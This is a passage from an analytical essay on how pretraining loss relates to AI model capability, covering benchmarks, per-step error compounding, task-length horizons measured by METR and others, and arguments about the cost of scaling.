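The measured gain also depends on the compute budget at which the methods are compared. Davidson guesses that companies ask how much compute last year's methods would need to match this year's larger model. If some new methods work better at larger scale, that comparison gives a larger gain than testing both years' methods at last year's budget. In his invented example, the gain is about 3 times by the first comparison and 2.5 times by the second.

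### Why a gain on benchmarks is not a gain in loss

The last column of the table is hypothetical because none of the four estimates was a direct measurement of loss on recent models. Benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as coding, but pretraining loss does not. For example, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

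Better data also makes it hard to compare models by their loss on any one collection of text, because each model does best on text like its training data. Patel and Han used benchmarks for this reason.

OpenAI's loss trend, which Pachocki published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), shows how far loss-based and benchmark-based estimates of efficiency can differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to reasoning models and other training after pretraining. A benchmark-based estimate would show large efficiency gains over the same period.

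The loss has since begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the trend and finds a decline of about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. The graph plots loss against release date rather than compute, so larger budgets, a lower coefficient or a higher exponent could each produce the bend. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by training models with its old and new recipes at each of several compute budgets and publishing the losses.

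## Do small reductions in loss still make models more capable?

Small reductions in loss often make models more capable, but the size of the reduction is a poor predictor of the size of the gain. A model can gain the improvement a task requires from a drop in loss too small to measure reliably, yet give the same answers after a much larger drop. On long tasks, making slightly fewer mistakes per step lets a model get much further before it fails. But the length of tasks that models can finish has grown faster than lower pretraining loss seems able to explain, so training after pretraining and longer thinking probably account for much of the recent progress.

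### Which tokens improve

Loss is an average over all tokens. Many are easy to predict, like the end of a half-written word, and others are almost impossible, like a stranger's surname. A task may depend on only a few tokens that fall between these extremes.

Suppose that one token in a thousand determines whether a piece of algebra is correct, and that a better model gives the correct token a probability of 90% instead of 10%. The loss on that token falls by 2.2 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022 nats, about a tenth of the difference that a new random seed makes, even though the model has gone from usually wrong to usually right. Loss can also fall without changing the output. Raising a token's probability from 60% to 70% lowers the loss on it by 0.15 nats, but a model that always picks its most likely token would have chosen it anyway.

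Small average gains also add up over a long text. If the loss on a 500-token solution falls by 0.02 nats per token, the whole solution becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. This ratio overstates the practical benefit, since a correct solution can take many forms and the improvement may come on other kinds of text. Still, a 1% fall in loss can greatly change what a model is likely to write.

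### From loss to test scores

Loss predicts ability best when the training text stays fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that, in this case, models with the same loss have similar abilities regardless of their size or length of training, even when their architectures are chosen at random. But the curve linking score to loss differs greatly between tasks, and on some tasks the score does not rise steadily as loss falls.

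Researchers often describe this curve with the formula

score = a × e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss on text held out from training, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, followed such a trend closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

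The choice of held-out text can even change which training data appears to produce better models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a reading task called CoQA. The RedPajama models scored higher at equal loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher at equal loss on a collection of computer code.

The details of a test also affect whether scores track loss. On a set of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that offered fewer answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together. Comparisons of today's largest models have the same problem, because their losses may differ by only a few hundredths of a nat.

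More detailed data improves the forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks. Standard curves based on average loss were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, while a neural network given the losses on individual tokens and the language model's earlier scores was off by 1.99. Averaging the loss seems to discard useful information, although the earlier scores may explain part of the improvement.

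Even 1.99 points is large compared with the gains from more compute. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, increasing compute from 10^25 to 10^26 operations lowers the loss by 0.032 nats. On a task where the error rate is proportional to e^L, this would reduce a 20% error rate to 19.4%.

*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with the same compute but on different text can perform differently. A fitted relationship between loss and score may therefore no longer hold when a developer changes the training data.

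### How small gains compound

A gain of half a point on a short test can matter much more on a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model that completes each step correctly with probability p. If steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, the model completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives the longest task it can finish that often, called its horizon:

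H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When mistakes are rare, the 50% horizon (the number of steps a model can complete without error half the time) is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps but makes the horizon ten times as long. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had earlier used similar assumptions to argue instead that accumulating errors doom models that write one token at a time.

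Even with compounding, a longer horizon takes much more compute. If the error rate per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, then with a compute exponent of 0.178, ten times the compute makes the horizon only 1.5 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 49 times the compute.

Sinha and colleagues point out that the horizon can double at regular intervals even as the gains in accuracy shrink. They cite a 2025 finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time was doubling every seven months. If lower pretraining loss were the only cause, compute would have to grow about 800-fold a year. The fourfold annual growth in compute that Kim and colleagues cite would lengthen the horizon by only 28% a year. If methods also became six times as efficient each year, the horizon would grow about 1.8-fold a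 year, well short of the 3.3-fold growth that METR found.

The error rate need not follow the reducible loss, because the few tokens that decide a task may improve much faster or more slowly than the average. If 0.1% of steps go wrong for reasons that more pretraining cannot fix, such as a missing instruction, the 50% horizon cannot exceed 693 steps.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested how far models get through a task when they are told what to do. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word from the list, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

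The team first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, about half of the attempts would still have been free of mistakes after 69 turns. Falling below half by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95% per turn at most.

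Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although their first-turn scores were almost the same. The gains did not appear to shrink as models grew, but the team had only four sizes per family, too few to fit a scaling law.

Another test measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. This time the leading models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering. The last column converts each result into an error rate per step using the formula above.

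| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.186% |

On a test of single additions, all four models would score above 99.8%, yet the best can complete a task 18 times as long as the worst can. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and often several good plans. Their measure also counts any mistake as failure, even one the model could have corrected.

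### Mistakes are not independent

The compounding formula assumes that one mistake does not make the next more likely. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history contained no errors, but errors still lowered their accuracy.

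Earlier mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that thought before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern, or that deleting their old reasoning from the history helped. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not think.

Models can also correct their mistakes. If a model gets 99% of steps right and corrects 90% of its errors in time, 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693 with no change in pretraining loss.

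The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of the formula for real tasks. *Listen to the posts* summarises it as a constant chance that an agent fails in each minute a human would need for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains evidence against reading this too literally. METR runs each task six times. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had roughly even odds, all six would turn out the same way on only a few percent of tasks.

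Differences between tasks therefore matter more than random slips. If a model cannot do one step of a task, making fewer slips on the other steps will not help it complete the task.

OpenAI's internal figures also support this. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the failure rate per hour of task length were constant, doubling the length would square the chance of success, so the agents would have completed about 21% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's estimate was 35%. In March, the agents completed an estimated 23% of the shorter tasks, which predicts 5% for the longer ones, but the estimate was 13%. However, researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so they may have kept the least promising long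 ones for themselves.

### Exponential spending for linear gains

Ord argues that scaling yields poor returns and that the charts make this hard to see. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* applies the argument to a chart of a reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for elite high school students. The points lie on a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually regard needing exponentially more resources for linear gains as a sign that a method has limited potential.

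Ord (2025) extends the case to the techniques that followed pretraining, arguing in *How well does RL scale?* that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. If so, future progress depends increasingly on compute used when answering, which is needed again each time the model is used.

The figure of a million matches the compute exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, since 2^(1/0.05) is about a million. But that is an apparent exponent, fitted to the total loss, which includes a part that more compute can't remove. Halving only the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute, which is large but not prohibitive.

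Accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on long tasks. A one-point gain from 98% to 99% halves the error rate and doubles the 50% horizon. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, exponential growth in spending produces exponential growth in task length, though at a much lower rate. Ord's point about cost still holds, because spending cannot multiply forever and a longer horizon has to be worth more than it costs.

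### The record in late 2026

The tasks that models can complete have kept getting longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

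Progress may even have sped up. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

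The OpenAI figures show a similar trend for real work. If failures come at a constant rate, the rise in success means that the 50% horizon grew about 1.9-fold between March and October, for both the shorter and the longer tasks. However, the mix of tasks also changed, so success may have risen simply because researchers became better at choosing what to delegate.

Models still perform far worse on real work than on benchmarks, especially when people need reliable results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. By Naam's figures, the measured time horizons at 80% success were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

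If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, a 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes suggests that many short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length. Some of these tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

Models show the same weakness on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

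The time horizons are less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR also warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when measured with its earlier set of tasks.

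Increasing task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is another reason not to treat human time as a count of equally risky steps.

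This record shows that progress on checkable tasks has not stalled. It does not refute Ord's point about cost, because METR's chart plots task length against release date and leaves out what developers spent to reach those lengths.

### Later training and longer thinking

Capability trends combine the effects of pretraining, later training and compute spent when answering, so they cannot be used alone to test the pretraining exponent. The last two effects can be large. In the running-sum experiment, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, whereas DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed more than 100. Pretraining loss cannot explain any of that difference, because DeepSeek trained R1 from the same pretrained base as V3.

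Reinforcement learning has also driven gains in coding and mathematics in particular, because it needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and a computer can check the results in those fields. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue. This pattern fits the gap between METR's checkable tasks and its tests of judgment better than pretraining loss does, since loss measures prediction across all the text.

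The compute used to produce answers has also grown. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. Average daily running time had grown elevenfold. Some of the rise in success on long tasks may come from this extra compute rather than from better models.

The contributions of pretraining and later training are hard to separate even in principle. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one, and better pretraining can make the model do so more often. A small reduction in loss could therefore lead to a larger gain after later training than it would on its own. None of these trends shows how large that effect is.

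### Reading a loss curve

If the training text, the tokens and the later training stay fixed, a forecaster can reasonably expect a model with lower loss to be better on average over many tasks. For a particular task, the forecaster should first check that scores follow loss in smaller models, then test whether the fitted curve predicts the score of the largest of them. The curve cannot predict an ability that appears suddenly or how well a model will catch its own errors.

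Comparisons between companies are much weaker evidence, because each company measures loss on its own text and divides that text into tokens differently. Models can also become more capable at nearly the same pretraining loss, as happened from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, so a flat stretch in one company's curve doesn't show that its models have stopped improving. A faster rise in capability also doesn't show that the pretraining exponent has increased.

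A developer could measure how the error rate per step depends on reducible loss by comparing several models pretrained with one recipe at different scales, then given the same later training and the same budget for thinking. Doubling the 50% horizon takes about 49 times the pretraining compute if errors fall in proportion to reducible loss, but only about 7 times if they fall with its square.
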